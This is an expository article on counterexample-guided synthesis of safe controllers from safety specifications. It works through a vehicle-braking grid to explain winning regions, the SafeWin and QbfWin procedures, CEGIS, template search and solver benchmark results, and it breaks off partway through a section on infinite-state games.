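# Counterexample-guided controller synthesis as a template for verifying learned policies

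## What does it mean for a controller to meet a safety specification?

Counterexample-guided controller synthesis is a family of methods that automatically build a controller from a safety specification, a written statement of what must never happen. A controller is any device or program that repeatedly reads the condition of a system and chooses an input for it, such as the logic of an automatic brake or a circuit that decides which processor may use a shared memory bus. In these methods, one program proposes an answer, a second looks for a counterexample, and the first uses the counterexample to propose again. Researchers developed this loop for circuits and other finite-state machines, and have more recently applied it to neural networks that learned a control task through training rather than from written rules.

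Verification checks whether an existing controller can ever break the specification, while synthesis starts from the specification alone and looks for a controller that never breaks it. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (Bloem, Egly and colleagues, 2016) describes verification as an exhaustive search with one unknown, the external inputs. Synthesis adds a second unknown, the controller itself, and for every input there must be some response that keeps to the specification. This nesting of "for every" and "there is" makes synthesis the harder problem. The resulting controller is correct by construction, provided the specification expresses what the designer wanted, which is a large assumption.

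The logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem at a summer institute at Cornell in 1957. He wanted a method that takes a requirement written in a suitable logic and produces a circuit that meets it, "or alternatively, to determine that there is no such circuit" (quoted in Thomas, 2007, *Constructing Winning Strategies in Infinite Games*). The second part matters because some requirements are impossible to meet, and a method that searched forever in those cases would not solve the problem. According to Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, Büchi and Landweber gave the first game-based solution in 1969, but for the logic they used, the running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Much of the later work looked for kinds of requirement that are easier to handle.

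Safety requirements state that certain bad things never happen. They exclude liveness requirements, which state that something good eventually happens. A designer can often work within this limit by replacing "eventually" with a deadline. For example, "every request gets an answer within ten steps" is a safety requirement, and any controller that meets it also answers every request eventually.

### A vehicle, a wall and a push

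A small example makes the definitions concrete. A vehicle is at distance d from a wall and moves towards it at speed v. In each step the controller applies a braking input u between −2 and 0, while something outside its control, say a slope or a gust of wind, adds a push w between 0 and 1. The new speed and distance are

v' = min(3, max(0, v + u + w))

d' = d − v'

so the speed never drops below 0 or rises above 3. The vehicle crashes when d falls below 0. Standing against the wall at d = 0 does not count as a crash. In the grid version all quantities are whole numbers, d runs from 0 to 7 and v from 0 to 3, and the vehicle starts at rest with (d, v) = (7, 0).

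The pair (d, v) is the *state*, which contains everything about the system that affects what happens next. The braking input u is the *control*, and the push w is the *disturbance*, which the controller does not choose. The two update equations form the *transition relation*, which links each state, control and disturbance to a next state. In the finite setting of Bloem and colleagues, every combination has exactly one next state. The *initial states* are those in which the system may start, here only (7, 0), and the *safe states* are those the designer accepts, here all with d ≥ 0. A *safety specification* consists of all these parts, so it includes both a model of how the system moves and the requirement that the system never reach an unsafe state.

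A *policy* is a function that maps the controller's observations to control actions, and a learned policy is one produced by training. The *closed loop* is the policy and the system it controls, running together over time. Safety is a property of the closed loop, since the same braking rule can be safe on one road and unsafe on another.

Suppose the controller follows the rule "coast with u = 0 while d is above 3, then brake fully with u = −2". If the push is 1 in every step, the vehicle goes from (7, 0) to (6, 1), (4, 2) and (1, 3). It then starts braking, but the next state is (−1, 2), a crash. A run like this, from an initial state to an unsafe one, is a *real violation* and shows that the controller does not meet the specification. If the threshold is raised by one, braking starts at d = 4. Listing everything the vehicle can do under either push then gives 11 reachable states, none of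 them a crash, so the new controller meets the specification.

Realistic systems have too many states to list by hand, so the checking is done with solvers. A SAT solver takes a formula over true/false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also contain, for instance, arithmetic. A ReLU network, a common form of learned policy, alternates weighted sums with the function max(0, z), so its output is piecewise linear. The vehicle's speed update can be written with the same operations, since min(3, max(0, z)) equals max(0, z) − max(0, z − 3).

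### Safety as a game

Synthesis has to find a controller that copes with every sequence of disturbances. Researchers usually treat each disturbance as an opponent's move. The opponent represents the "for every" in this requirement, and doesn't imply that a disturbance such as a slope is intended to make the vehicle crash.

In the *safety game*, the environment picks an initial state, and play then continues for infinitely many rounds. In each round, the environment chooses a disturbance, the controller responds with a control, and the transition relation gives the next state. The controller wins if and only if every state visited is safe.

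The order of moves is part of the specification. Here the controller sees the disturbance before it responds, as in Büchi and Landweber's game. Finkbeiner also describes the reverse order, in which the controller commits first. The order can change who wins. If the controller must output the same bit as the environment in every round, it can always win by copying when it moves second, but when it moves first, the environment can beat it immediately by choosing the other bit. In the braking example, the order doesn't change the set of states from which the controller can stay safe, because full braking is the safest response to every push. A policy that reads distance and speed but cannot sense the coming push is in the harder position of moving first.

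The basic game, the first model in the textbook *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023), also assumes that two players with opposed aims take turns, that there are no chance moves, and that both players have perfect information, meaning they see everything that has happened. A controller with a noisy or partial sensor lacks perfect information. The classic solution is to replace each state of the game with the set of states the controller cannot rule out, but a system with n states can have up to 2^n such sets.

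In a safety game, a controller gains nothing by remembering the history of the run. We call a state good if some strategy, with any amount of memory, stays safe forever from there. For any disturbance in a good state, that strategy has a reply, and the next state is also good because the rest of the strategy still works from it. We can therefore fix one such reply for each pair of good state and disturbance. A controller that starts in a good state and uses these replies only reaches good states, all of which are safe. Its strategy is *memoryless*, meaning that each reply depends only on the current state and disturbance.

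The argument assumes that each state is either safe or unsafe, regardless of how the vehicle reached it. A rule such as "never travel at speed 3 twice in one journey" forbids certain histories instead. *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later* (2022) studies how much memory such broader safety objectives require. For the speed rule, the designer can add a flag to the state that records whether the vehicle has already reached speed 3. The state then includes the necessary memory, so the argument applies again.

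### Computing the winning region

The good states together form the *winning region*, the set of all states from which some controller can stay safe forever. The standard textbook procedure computes it by elimination. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* calls the procedure SafeWin. For a set of states F, let Force(F) be the set of states from which, for every disturbance, some control leads to a next state inside F. Then:

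1. Let F be the set of all safe states.
2. Replace F with the states that lie in both F and Force(F).
3. If an initial state has dropped out, stop and report that no controller exists.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until F no longer changes, then return F.

A fixpoint is a set that another pass leaves unchanged. On a finite system, the procedure must reach one because every pass before the last removes at least one state.

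On the braking grid, F starts with the 32 uncrashed states. The worst push is w = 1 and the best reply is u = −2, so in the worst case the speed falls by one per step until it reaches 0. The next speed is 1 from (0, 2) and 2 from (0, 3) and (1, 3). The vehicle hits the wall in all three cases, so the first pass removes these states. The state (2, 3) stays in F after the first pass because its worst-case successor, (0, 2), has not crashed. But (0, 2) is no longer in F, so the second pass removes (2, 3). The third pass removes nothing, and 28 states remain.

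| | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| v = 1 | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| v = 2 | out, pass 1 | kept | kept | kept |
| v = 3 | out, pass 1 | out, pass 1 | out, pass 2 | kept |

The kept states are those with

d ≥ max(0, v − 1) + max(0, v − 2).

The right-hand side is the worst-case braking distance. At speed 3 the vehicle still covers 2 and then 1 before it stops, so it needs 3. At speed 2 it needs 1, and at lower speeds it needs 0.

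Not having crashed is therefore a weaker condition than being able to avoid a crash. The four removed states are all safe by the specification's definition, but the environment can force a crash from each of them. The pass number gives the number of steps this takes, which is two from (2, 3). *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* describes the same computation from the opponent's side, as the attractor of the unsafe states. The attractor's i-th layer holds the states from which the opponent can force a visit to an unsafe state within i steps. The failed braking rule entered one of the removed states, (1, 3), one step before the crash. Every state up to and including (1, 3) had passed the test d ≥ 0, so a monitor that checked only for crashes would have raised no alarm until the crash itself.

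"Can force" refers to the worst disturbance, however unlikely it is. Without a push, full braking saves the vehicle in states (0, 2), (1, 3) and (2, 3), and only (0, 3) is lost whatever the environment does. If strong pushes are rare, a driver might accept the risk at (2, 3). The safety game cannot represent that tradeoff, but its guarantee doesn't require an estimate of how often pushes occur.

The answer also depends on the model. Suppose the brakes are half as strong, with u no lower than −1. A constant push of 1 then cancels full braking, so the controller can't guarantee that a moving vehicle will slow down, and the winning region shrinks to the eight states with v = 0. SafeWin now needs eight passes to remove the other 24, since the vehicle at (7, 1) reaches the wall after seven steps and crashes on the eighth. If the specification describes the strong brakes but the real vehicle has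 the weak ones, the 28-state winning region is correct for the model but doesn't guarantee the real vehicle's safety.

The braking example still settles on the same inequality after two passes if we use real numbers instead of whole numbers, but this isn't guaranteed for other systems. *Localized Attractor Computations for Infinite-State Games (Full Version)* (2024) deals with infinite-state games in which the plain iteration never ends, and uses a technique called acceleration to reach the limit directly.

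### From a set of states to a controller

A designer who only wants one safe controller does not need the whole winning region. Bloem, Könighofer and Seidl (2013), in *SAT-Based Synthesis Methods for Safety Specs*, give three conditions on a set of states W that are enough:

1. W contains every initial state.
2. W contains only safe states.
3. From every state in W, for every disturbance, some control leads to a next state in W.

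A set with these properties is a *winning area*. (Terms vary: their paper calls any such set a winning region, and others write "winning set".)

A winning area W yields a safe controller. At each step, the controller reads the state and the disturbance and applies any control whose next state lies in W. Condition 3 guarantees that such a control exists. The run starts in W by condition 1 and stays there, so by condition 2 it never reaches an unsafe state. Conversely, if a safe controller exists, a memoryless one does too, and the states reachable under the memoryless controller satisfy all three conditions. A specification therefore has a safe controller exactly when it has a winning area, so we can find a controller by searching for a winning area.

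The braking grid has many winning areas, the largest of which is the 28-state winning region. The 11 states that the vehicle can reach when braking starts at d = 4 form another. The 32 uncrashed states do not form a winning area, because condition 3 fails at the three states that the first pass removed. The smallest winning area is the single state (7, 0), where the controller responds to every push with full braking, so the vehicle never moves. This controller meets the specification because a safety specification does not require the vehicle to make progress.

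Larger areas leave the controller more freedom. To stay in the winning region, the controller at (3, 3) must brake fully against a push of 1, but with no push it may choose −1 or −2. The most permissive safe strategy allows every control that keeps the system in the winning region. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives the classical result that this strategy is unique and memoryless, and that the time to compute it grows with the number of states times the number of actions. A designer can then use another criterion, such as speed or comfort, to choose among the permitted controls.

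A function can also describe the winning area, instead of a list of states. The function d − max(0, v − 1) − max(0, v − 2) is non-negative on exactly the 28 winning states. A vehicle that always brakes fully never leaves those states, so the function is a certificate for that policy.

### What it costs

If the system is given as an explicit graph, with a node for every state and an edge for every move, solving the safety game takes time linear in the size of the graph. An efficient implementation works backwards from the unsafe states and handles each edge a bounded number of times, whereas SafeWin rescans all states in every pass. This gives the bound stated in *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022), which is proportional to the number of edges. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the printed *Games on Graphs*, Fijalkow (2026) calls the linear-time algorithm for the mirror-image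 problem, in which a player tries to reach a target, the most fundamental result in the book.

In practice, specifications are usually written as circuits, programs or formulas over variables rather than as graphs, and n true/false variables describe up to 2^n states. Five bits encode the uncrashed states of the braking grid. Including twenty on/off signals from other parts of the vehicle adds only twenty variables to the description, but the graph grows to more than 33 million nodes. Deciding whether a safe controller exists is EXPTIME-complete in the size of the symbolic description, which means that exponential time is enough and that no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time. For requirements in linear temporal logic, a common language that also covers liveness, the worst case is doubly exponential.

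Symbolic methods are meant to avoid the worst case by storing a set of states as a formula that is true on exactly those states, without writing out the graph. For example, if the integers from 0 to 65,535 are written in 16 bits, the formula for the 32,768 even ones is just "the last bit is 0". Bloem and colleagues report that every entry in the 2014 and 2015 synthesis competitions except their own stored its formulas as binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that branch on one variable at a time. These diagrams can also grow exponentially. For a circuit that multiplies two n-bit numbers, at least one output needs at least 2^(n/8) nodes under any ordering of the variables. SafeWin also computes each intermediate set exactly, although the controller needs only the last one. Learning the final set from counterexamples can avoid that work.

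## How does the counterexample loop compute a safe controller?

A counterexample loop starts with a guess, searches for one example that shows the guess is wrong, corrects the guess, and repeats until no such example exists. The general form of this loop is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), where "inductive" means that it generalises from examples. Course slides from the University of Washington trace it to a 2006 conference paper by the computer scientist Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues, who wanted to complete half-written programs rather than build controllers.

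### Filling the holes in a program

*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes a language in which a programmer writes the outline of a program and leaves holes for the details. Suppose the programmer wants to isolate the lowest zero bit of a binary word x, so that 01010011 gives 00000100. They remember that the trick involves adding constants, a negation and a bitwise "and", but not which constants. They write ~(x + ??) & (x + ??), where each ?? is a hole, and add a slow but obviously correct program for comparison. The synthesiser fills the holes with 0 and 1 in less than a second.

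Write h for the values in the holes and x for the program's input. The task is to find one h that makes the program correct for every x. CEGIS keeps a list of inputs and works as follows:

1. Start with an empty list or a single random input.
2. The learner looks for an h that is correct on every input in the list. If there is none, stop and report failure.
3. The verifier looks for an input x on which this h goes wrong. If there is none, return h.
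4. Add x to the list and go back to step 2.

The full task nests "for every x" inside "there is an h", but the loop splits it into two searches without that nesting, each of which an ordinary SAT solver can do. The learner searches for an h that works on a fixed set of inputs, and the verifier then holds that h fixed and searches for an input on which it fails.

For example, a program might have to compute x + x as x · ??, where ?? is an unknown constant. If the first input is 0, every constant works, and the learner might propose 7. The verifier can then return x = 1, because 7 · 1 is not 1 + 1. Only 2 works for this input, so the learner proposes it and the verifier accepts.

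On finite domains the loop always ends. Every new candidate is correct on all the listed inputs, so the verifier never returns the same input twice and eventually runs out of inputs. The loop's answer is also correct. If it returns an h, that h has passed a check against every input. If it reports that no h exists, then no h works on the listed inputs, so none can work on all inputs.

This argument gives a bound on the running time that is too large to be useful. Solar-Lezama reports that even simple sketches can have 2^32 inputs, and that some have more than 2^300 ways to fill the holes. The method relies on the empirical hypothesis that a few inputs usually cover all the corner cases, so that any program that handles those inputs is correct. In one sketch of the AES encryption cipher, the synthesiser found more than 1,024 constants of 32 bits each after trying only 600 candidates. One can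 write sketches for which the hypothesis fails and the loop has to go through every input.

The learner receives only the inputs that the verifier returns, so a designer can replace the verifier without changing the learner. Solar-Lezama mentions automated test generation as a faster substitute. But if a verifier can miss errors, its acceptance no longer proves that the program is correct. Even the standard verifier for sketches checks only inputs up to a fixed size.

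### Learning a winning region

Finding a winning area is harder than filling holes because the unknown is a whole set of states instead of a few constants. The test for each state also has another "there is" inside it, since for every disturbance some control must keep the system in the set. A template can fix the form of the set in advance, so that only a few parameters remain unknown. QbfWin, a procedure from *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications*, builds a description of the set as it goes, without fixing its form.

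QbfWin adapts *query learning*, which the computer scientist Dana Angluin introduced. A student tries to find a formula that a teacher knows. The student can propose a formula and ask whether it is equivalent to the target, and if it isn't, the teacher returns an assignment on which the two differ. In synthesis, no teacher knows the winning region in advance, so QbfWin uses a test that doesn't require knowing it. It checks whether the current set F contains a state from which the disturbance can force the system out of F. If so, F can't be the winning region, because a controller can always keep the system inside the winning region.

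The procedure represents F as a formula over true/false variables. A *literal* is a variable or its negation, and a single state is a list of literals, one for each variable. If we drop some literals from the list, we get a *block*, the set of all states that agree on the remaining ones. Each dropped literal doubles the size of the block. To remove a block from F, the procedure adds a *clause* that requires at least one of the block's literals to be false. QbfWin works as follows:

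1. If some initial state is unsafe, report failure. Otherwise, let F be the set of all safe states.
2. Look for a state in F and a disturbance for which every control leads out of F. If there is none, return F.
3. Generalise the state. Try to drop each of its literals in turn, and leave a literal out if the disturbance can still force an exit from every state of F in the enlarged block.
4. If the block contains an initial state, report failure.
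5. Remove the whole block from F and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the verifier, and steps 3 to 5 are the learner. The state that step 2 returns is an *inductive counterexample*, meaning a state inside the candidate set from which the system can leave the set in one step. The system may never reach this state.

The questions in steps 2 and 3 mix "there is" and "for every", so they require a solver for quantified Boolean formulas (QBF), which extend SAT formulas with these two phrases. QBF solvers can also run SafeWin directly, but the formulas then grow with each pass. In pass j, the test for whether the set has changed contains j copies of the transition relation and 2j − 1 switches between "for every" and "there is". Each question in QbfWin contains one copy and two switches, but QbfWin may need to solve many more questions.

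### The braking grid in bits

To run QbfWin on the braking grid, we write the speed as two bits, v1 and v0, and the distance as three bits, d2, d1 and d0, with the most significant bit first. A sixth bit, e, becomes 1 when the vehicle crashes and stays 1. The safe states are those with e = 0, so F starts as the formula ¬e, which covers 32 states.

Suppose step 2 first returns (0, 2), a vehicle at the wall with speed 2. Against a push of 1, even full braking leaves it with speed 1, and it crashes. Its literals are v1, ¬v0, ¬d2, ¬d1, ¬d0 and ¬e, and step 3 tries to drop them in this order:

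- Without v1, the block would include (0, 0), where the vehicle can stay at rest. The literal has to stay.
- Without ¬v0, the block grows to (0, 2) and (0, 3). The disturbance can force a crash from both, so the literal goes.
- Without ¬d2, ¬d1 or ¬d0, the block would include a vehicle with speed 2 at distance 4, 2 or 1, and each of these can still brake in time. All three literals stay.
- The literal ¬e goes as well, because F already excludes every crashed state.

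The remaining block has v1 = 1 and d2 = d1 = d0 = 0. From one example at speed 2, the procedure has learned that any speed of 2 or more is too fast at the wall. Two more rounds complete the winning region:

| Round | State found (d, v) | Clause added to F | States removed | States left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 2) | ¬v1 ∨ d2 ∨ d1 ∨ d0 | (0, 2), (0, 3) | 30 |
| 2 | (1, 3) | ¬v1 ∨ ¬v0 ∨ d2 ∨ d1 | (1, 3) | 29 |
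| 3 | (2, 3) | ¬v1 ∨ ¬v0 ∨ d2 ∨ d0 | (2, 3) | 28 |

Here ∨ means "or". The three clauses and ¬e together describe exactly the 28 winning states that SafeWin found. As in SafeWin, the loop can remove (2, 3) only after removing (0, 2).

Generalisation saves only one round here, because the grid has four states to remove. It saves far more once we add the twenty on/off signals from other parts of the vehicle. If the signals have no effect on braking, each of the four losing states becomes 2^20 losing states, or 4,194,304 in total. A loop that removed one state at a time would need that many rounds. QbfWin drops all twenty signal literals from each counterexample and still finishes after the same three clauses, with at most 26 extra questions per round.

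The order in which step 3 tries the literals can change the result. If step 2 had first returned (0, 3), dropping v0 first would give the clause from round 1, but dropping ¬d0 first would give the clause from round 2. Computing every possible generalisation of each counterexample helped on some problems and slowed others, so it is off by default.

### Why the answer is correct

The proof uses the invariant that the winning region W always lies inside F. This is true at the start, because F contains all the safe states and W contains only safe ones. Now suppose it is true before a removal. From each state that QbfWin removes, the disturbance can force the system out of F, and therefore out of W, since W lies inside F. But from any state in W, the controller can always keep the system in W. The removed state was therefore not in W, so the invariant still holds after the removal.

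If the loop returns F, then F contains every initial state, contains only safe states, and has no state from which the disturbance can force an exit. These are the three conditions for a winning area. A controller can stay safe forever from any state in a winning area, so F lies inside W. Since W also lies inside F, the two are equal.

If the loop reports failure, some initial state was unsafe or was about to leave F. By the invariant, that state is not in W, so no controller exists. The loop must end in one of these two ways, because every round removes at least one state and there are only finitely many. Which counterexample the solver returns and the order in which step 3 tries the literals affect only the loop's speed.

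### Two SAT solvers instead of one QBF solver

Most researchers believe that QBF, which is PSPACE-complete, is strictly harder than SAT, which is NP-complete. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* therefore splits the question in step 2 between two SAT solvers.

The first solver searches for a state in F, a disturbance and a control that together lead out of F. A different control might keep the system in F, so the second solver keeps the same state and disturbance and searches for one. If there is none, the state is a genuine counterexample, and the loop generalises and removes it. If there is one, the loop records that this disturbance is harmless in this state, and the first solver searches again.

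On the braking grid, the first solver might return the state (2, 2) with a push of 1 and no braking. The speed rises to 3 and the vehicle crashes. The second solver then finds that full braking leads to (1, 1), so (2, 2) stays in F.

SAT solvers also reduce the computation needed for generalisation. When a solver finds that a formula has no solution, it can return an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the fixed literals that already rules out every solution. The loop can then drop the other literals. In this version, the disturbance stays fixed during generalisation, so the loop may drop fewer literals than QbfWin would. This makes no difference in the braking example, because a push of 1 is the worst disturbance in every state.

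The records of harmless disturbances can become outdated. A push of 1 is harmless in (2, 3) at first, because full braking leads to (0, 2), but it is no longer harmless once (0, 2) is removed from F. A simple version of the procedure deletes all its records whenever F changes, and then has to rediscover most of them. A better version uses the first solver to find steps that leave an older copy of F. The older copy contains all of F, so any step out of it is also a step out of F, and the records stay valid as long as the copy doesn't change. When the first solver finds no more such steps, the procedure updates the copy to match F and clears the records. It stops when the solver finds no such steps and the copy already matches F.

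### How well the loop performs

Demiurge, a tool that implements these methods, was tested on 350 problems from SyntComp, the annual competition for reactive synthesis tools. Each method had 10,000 seconds and 8 GB of memory per problem to find a winning strategy or show that none exists.

| Method | Problems solved (of 350) |
|---|---|
| QbfWin with preprocessing | 193 |
| Plain SAT learning | 224 |
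| SAT learning with reachability | 255 |
| SAT learning with reachability and expansion | 279 |
| SafeWin with binary decision diagrams | 281 |
| Three methods in parallel | 307 |
| AbsSynthe | 311 |

Preprocessing simplifies each quantified formula before it reaches the QBF solver, and without it QbfWin solved only 179 problems. Switching to SAT solvers brought the total to 224, even though it can greatly increase the number of rounds. On one problem about adding binary numbers, the SAT version went through about 65,000 possible counterexamples in 90 seconds, whereas QbfWin needs only two rounds on problems of this type. But each QbfWin round takes far more computation, and QbfWin solved only 10 of the 20 addition problems, while plain SAT learning solved 8.

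The reachability optimisation lets the loop remove some winning states that the system can never reach. When it generalises a counterexample, it ignores any state that is not initial and that no state of F outside the block leads to. On the braking grid, a vehicle could only arrive at (5, 3) from distance 8, which doesn't exist. The loop can therefore remove (5, 3) in the same block as (1, 3), and similarly (6, 3) in the same block as (2, 3). It ends with 26 states instead of 28. These states are no longer the whole winning region, but they are still a winning area, which is enough to build a safe controller. The check goes back only one step, so it misses some unreachable states. For example, a vehicle that starts at rest at distance 7 can never reach (2, 3), because it would first have to pass through (5, 2) or (5, 3), which are also unreachable. The check still treats (2, 3) as reachable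 because (5, 2) is in F.

Blocks get larger as a result, and solving was considerably faster. Plain SAT learning solved 224 problems, taking up to 9,450 seconds on each. With the reachability optimisation, the 224 easiest problems took at most 470 seconds each.

Expansion reduces false alarms from the first solver. It copies the transition relation once for every possible control, so the solver returns only a state and disturbance for which every control leads out. Three braking levels require three copies, but n control bits can require 2^n. For one buffer design, direct copying would have produced about 5 billion logic gates, which the authors' simplifications reduced to 1.5 million. Adding expansion cut the time limit needed to solve the 254 easiest problems from 6,800 seconds to 268.

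The parallel version runs the optimised SAT learner, a template-based search and an older SAT method at the same time. The SAT learner and the older method exchange clauses as they find them, while the template-based search only receives clauses and stops the others once it finds a solution. The parallel version solved its 279 easiest problems in at most 105 seconds each, while the SAT learner alone needed up to 9,920 seconds. This speedup of more than 90 times is too large to come from using three processors alone, and the authors attribute most of it to the methods' different strengths.

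These results don't show that learning from counterexamples is better than computing the sets exactly. SafeWin with decision diagrams, in a version students wrote for a course, solved two more problems than the best single learning method. It also solved all 48 realistic buffer designs, while the optimised SAT learner solved 37, although the designs came from a tool that also used decision diagrams and may have favoured SafeWin. On 16 hard drive controllers, the parallel version solved all 16, AbsSynthe solved 7 and SafeWin solved 6. The loop can do very badly on the counter problems, where computing the winning region for a k-bit counter takes around 2^(k−1) rounds, or about half a billion for k = 30.

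Once F is known, Demiurge still has to choose one control for each situation and turn the choices into a circuit. In the parallel version, this took 48% of the total time. A separate model checker then ran on every finished circuit. It found no errors but ran out of time on some circuits, which could be checked only for runs of limited length.

### Refining the model, and searching over runs

AbsSynthe, the tool that solved the most problems, uses *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*. Unlike CEGIS, which keeps the model of the system fixed and changes the proposed answer, this method starts with a simplified model and adds detail when the model is too coarse to give an answer. AbsSynthe first tracks only some of the state variables and computes an outer set that contains the winning region and an inner set that lies within it. A controller exists if the initial state is in the inner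 set, and none exists if it is outside the outer set. Otherwise, the tool adds more variables. Tracking only the distance would not settle the braking example, because the vehicle can't avoid the wall if it is assumed to be always moving at speed 3, but is safe if it is assumed to be at rest.

A loop can also search over runs of the game without describing the winning states. Narodytska, Legg and colleagues, in *Solving Games without Controllable Predecessor*, do this for games where the controller must reach a goal within a fixed number of rounds. Their solver first assumes the environment cooperates and finds a run that reaches the goal. It then looks for moves by which the environment could spoil this plan, adds the first of them to a tree of moves that the controller must be able to answer, and plans again. In the worst case, the tree must include every possible move. In tests on models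 of four hardware devices, however, the tree averaged only 1.03 to 1.2 branches per node, so very few of the environment's moves mattered. The solver outperformed a decision-diagram tool on the two devices whose winning sets had no compact diagram, and did worse on the other two.

Safety games have no last round, so checking runs of a fixed length can't show that a controller stays safe forever. Legg's *A counterexample guided method for reactive synthesis* adapts the approach to safety by extracting a set of states from each successful strategy. A SAT solver searches for runs that defeat the current strategy, and the loop improves the strategy until it wins the simplified game. Interpolation then approximates the set of states from which the strategy wins. The loop refines the simplified game until this approximation stops changing and is enough to prove that a safe controller exists.

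## What is gained and lost by fixing the form of the answer in advance?

QbfWin builds its description of the winning region clause by clause, with no limit on the number of clauses. A *template* sets such a limit. It is a formula H(x, k) over the state variables x and a list of extra true/false variables k, its parameters. Once we choose values for k, only x is left, and the formula describes a set of states. The solver then searches for values of k instead of searching for a set. (A neural network with a fixed layout is also a template, with its weights as the parameters.)

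*Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* combines the three conditions for a winning area in a single query:

∃k ∀x, i ∃c, x′: (I(x) → H(x, k)) ∧ (H(x, k) → P(x)) ∧ (H(x, k) → (T(x, i, c, x′) ∧ H(x′, k)))

Here i is the disturbance, c is the control and x′ is the next state. The symbols I, P and T describe the initial states, the safe states and the transition relation. The three bracketed parts express the three conditions in order. If a QBF solver finds suitable values for k, it has found a winning area without needing a loop. The approach relies on many specifications having some winning area with a short description, even when the full winning region is complicated.

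### A template made of clauses

The simplest template is a list of at most N clauses. Each clause has one parameter that switches it on or off, and two parameters for each state variable, which decide whether the variable appears in the clause and whether it is negated. With |x| state variables, this gives 2·N·|x| + N parameters. If N is too small, the template may not contain any winning area, and if it is too large, solving takes longer than necessary. Demiurge therefore tries N = 1, 2, 3 and 4, then doubles N after each failure.

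The braking grid has six state variables, so each clause costs 13 parameters. With N = 1, the search fails. The clause has to exclude every crashed state, and only ¬e does this without also excluding the initial state, because any further literal would let some crashed states back in. But ¬e describes all 32 uncrashed states, which are not a winning area. With N = 2 and 26 parameters, the search succeeds and returns

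¬e ∧ ¬v1

or "not crashed, and never faster than 1". At speed 0 or 1, full braking stops the vehicle within one step even against a push of 1, so this rule is safe at any distance, including right at the wall.

No other winning area fits into two clauses. One clause is needed for ¬e, so the other must exclude all four losing states. These states share only two literals, v1 (speed at least 2) and ¬d2 (distance at most 3). Excluding only states with both would leave (4, 3) in the set, but a push of 1 leads from there to (2, 2), which is excluded. Excluding every state with distance at most 3 would leave (4, 2), but a push leads from there to (3, 1), which is also excluded. The only remaining choice for the second clause is ¬v1.

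The result has 16 states, while the winning region has 28. Describing the full region takes four clauses and 52 parameters. The shorter description gives the controller less freedom. At (6, 1), the controller must brake against a push of 1 to keep the speed at 1, although the winning region allows speed 3 at any distance of 3 or more.

Replacing H with (H ∧ P) ∨ I in the template also guarantees the first two conditions by construction. The solver then only has to check that the controller can stay inside the set. For the vehicle, the single clause ¬v1 is enough, and the solver could return the initial state alone.

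### When no answer fits

A failed search at some N shows only that no winning area can be described with N clauses. On the braking grid, N = 1 fails although safe controllers exist. If the brakes are half as strong, N = 2 fails as well, because only states with speed 0 are safe and describing them takes three clauses (¬e, ¬v1 and ¬v0).

Now suppose the vehicle with weak brakes starts at (7, 1). SafeWin shows that no controller can keep it safe. The template search fails at every N, but its failure doesn't prove that no controller exists until N reaches 64 (2^6), because a smaller template may not cover every formula over six variables. With 30 variables, the template would have to allow more than a billion clauses. In practice, a template search that finds nothing usually times out, and the designer doesn't learn whether the specification is achievable.

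### How templates performed

A version of CEGIS can answer the query with ordinary SAT solvers. The learner looks for values of k that work for every state-disturbance pair on its list. For each pair, it adds a new copy of the variables for the control and the next state, because the controller may respond differently to each one. The verifier checks the resulting set with the same two-solver method as plain SAT learning, and adds a new pair to the list if the check fails.

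On the 350 competition problems, this version solved 115. The single QBF query solved 111 with preprocessing and 72 without it. The results varied greatly between types of problem:

| Type of problem | Instances | Templates with SAT solvers | Optimised SAT learning | AbsSynthe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 28 | 28 | 24 | 24 |
| Counters with a multiplier | 24 | 24 | 12 | 16 |
| Bus arbiters (amba) | 27 | 0 | 21 | 27 |
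| Buffers (genbuf) | 48 | 0 | 37 | 48 |
| Hard drive controllers | 16 | 0 | 10 | 7 |

In the counter problems, an n-bit counter must never reach its maximum value, and the controller can reset it only at 2^(n−1) − 1, just before the top bit turns on. If the controller misses this moment, the counter will eventually reach the maximum, so every value in the upper half is losing. Iterative methods find these values by working down from the maximum, which takes many rounds. But the winning states have a short description, "the top bit is 0", and the template search found an answer in under 8 seconds for each of the 28 instances.

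The template search solved none of the arbiters or buffers, which are realistic hardware designs. This is a serious weakness, since the counters are artificial problems that researchers wrote to stress the other methods. Templates built from logic gates instead of clauses gave similar results.

The template search usually found an answer quickly or not at all, so the parallel version of Demiurge gives each attempt only 20 seconds. In that version, the search only has to add the clauses that the SAT learner has not yet found. This let it complete the answer for some of the buffers that it could not solve alone, including a very large one, where it saved only about 10% of the running time.

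### Infinitely many states

On a finite grid, a template is optional because SafeWin or QbfWin will eventually find the winning region. If the road has no end or distance is a real number, the system has infinitely many states, and a learner that removes losing states one by one may never finish. It has to propose infinite sets instead, so it needs a finite way to describe them.

*An Automaton Learning Approach to Solving Safety Games over Infinite Graphs* (Neider and Topcu, 2016) describes sets of game states with finite automata. Each game state is written as a word. For example, s followed by two strokes can stand for "the system moves next, from position 2". An automaton reads a word one symbol at a time and either accepts or rejects it. An automaton with a handful of internal states can accept infinitely many words, and so describe infinitely many game states. *Learning-Based Synthesis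 of Safety Controllers* (Neider and Markgraf, 2019) instead uses decision trees, which sort states by a series of yes/no tests such as "is x less than 3?".

Both papers treat each player's turn as a separate state. In the braking example, the environment moves from (d, v) by choosing a push w, and the controller then moves from (d, v, w) by choosing how hard to brake. The verifier checks a proposed set against the conditions for a winning area, and if the set fails, it returns one of four kinds of counterexample:

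- A *positive* counterexample is an initial state that is missing from the set. Every later proposal must include it.
- A *negative* counterexample is an unsafe state in the set. Every later proposal must exclude it.
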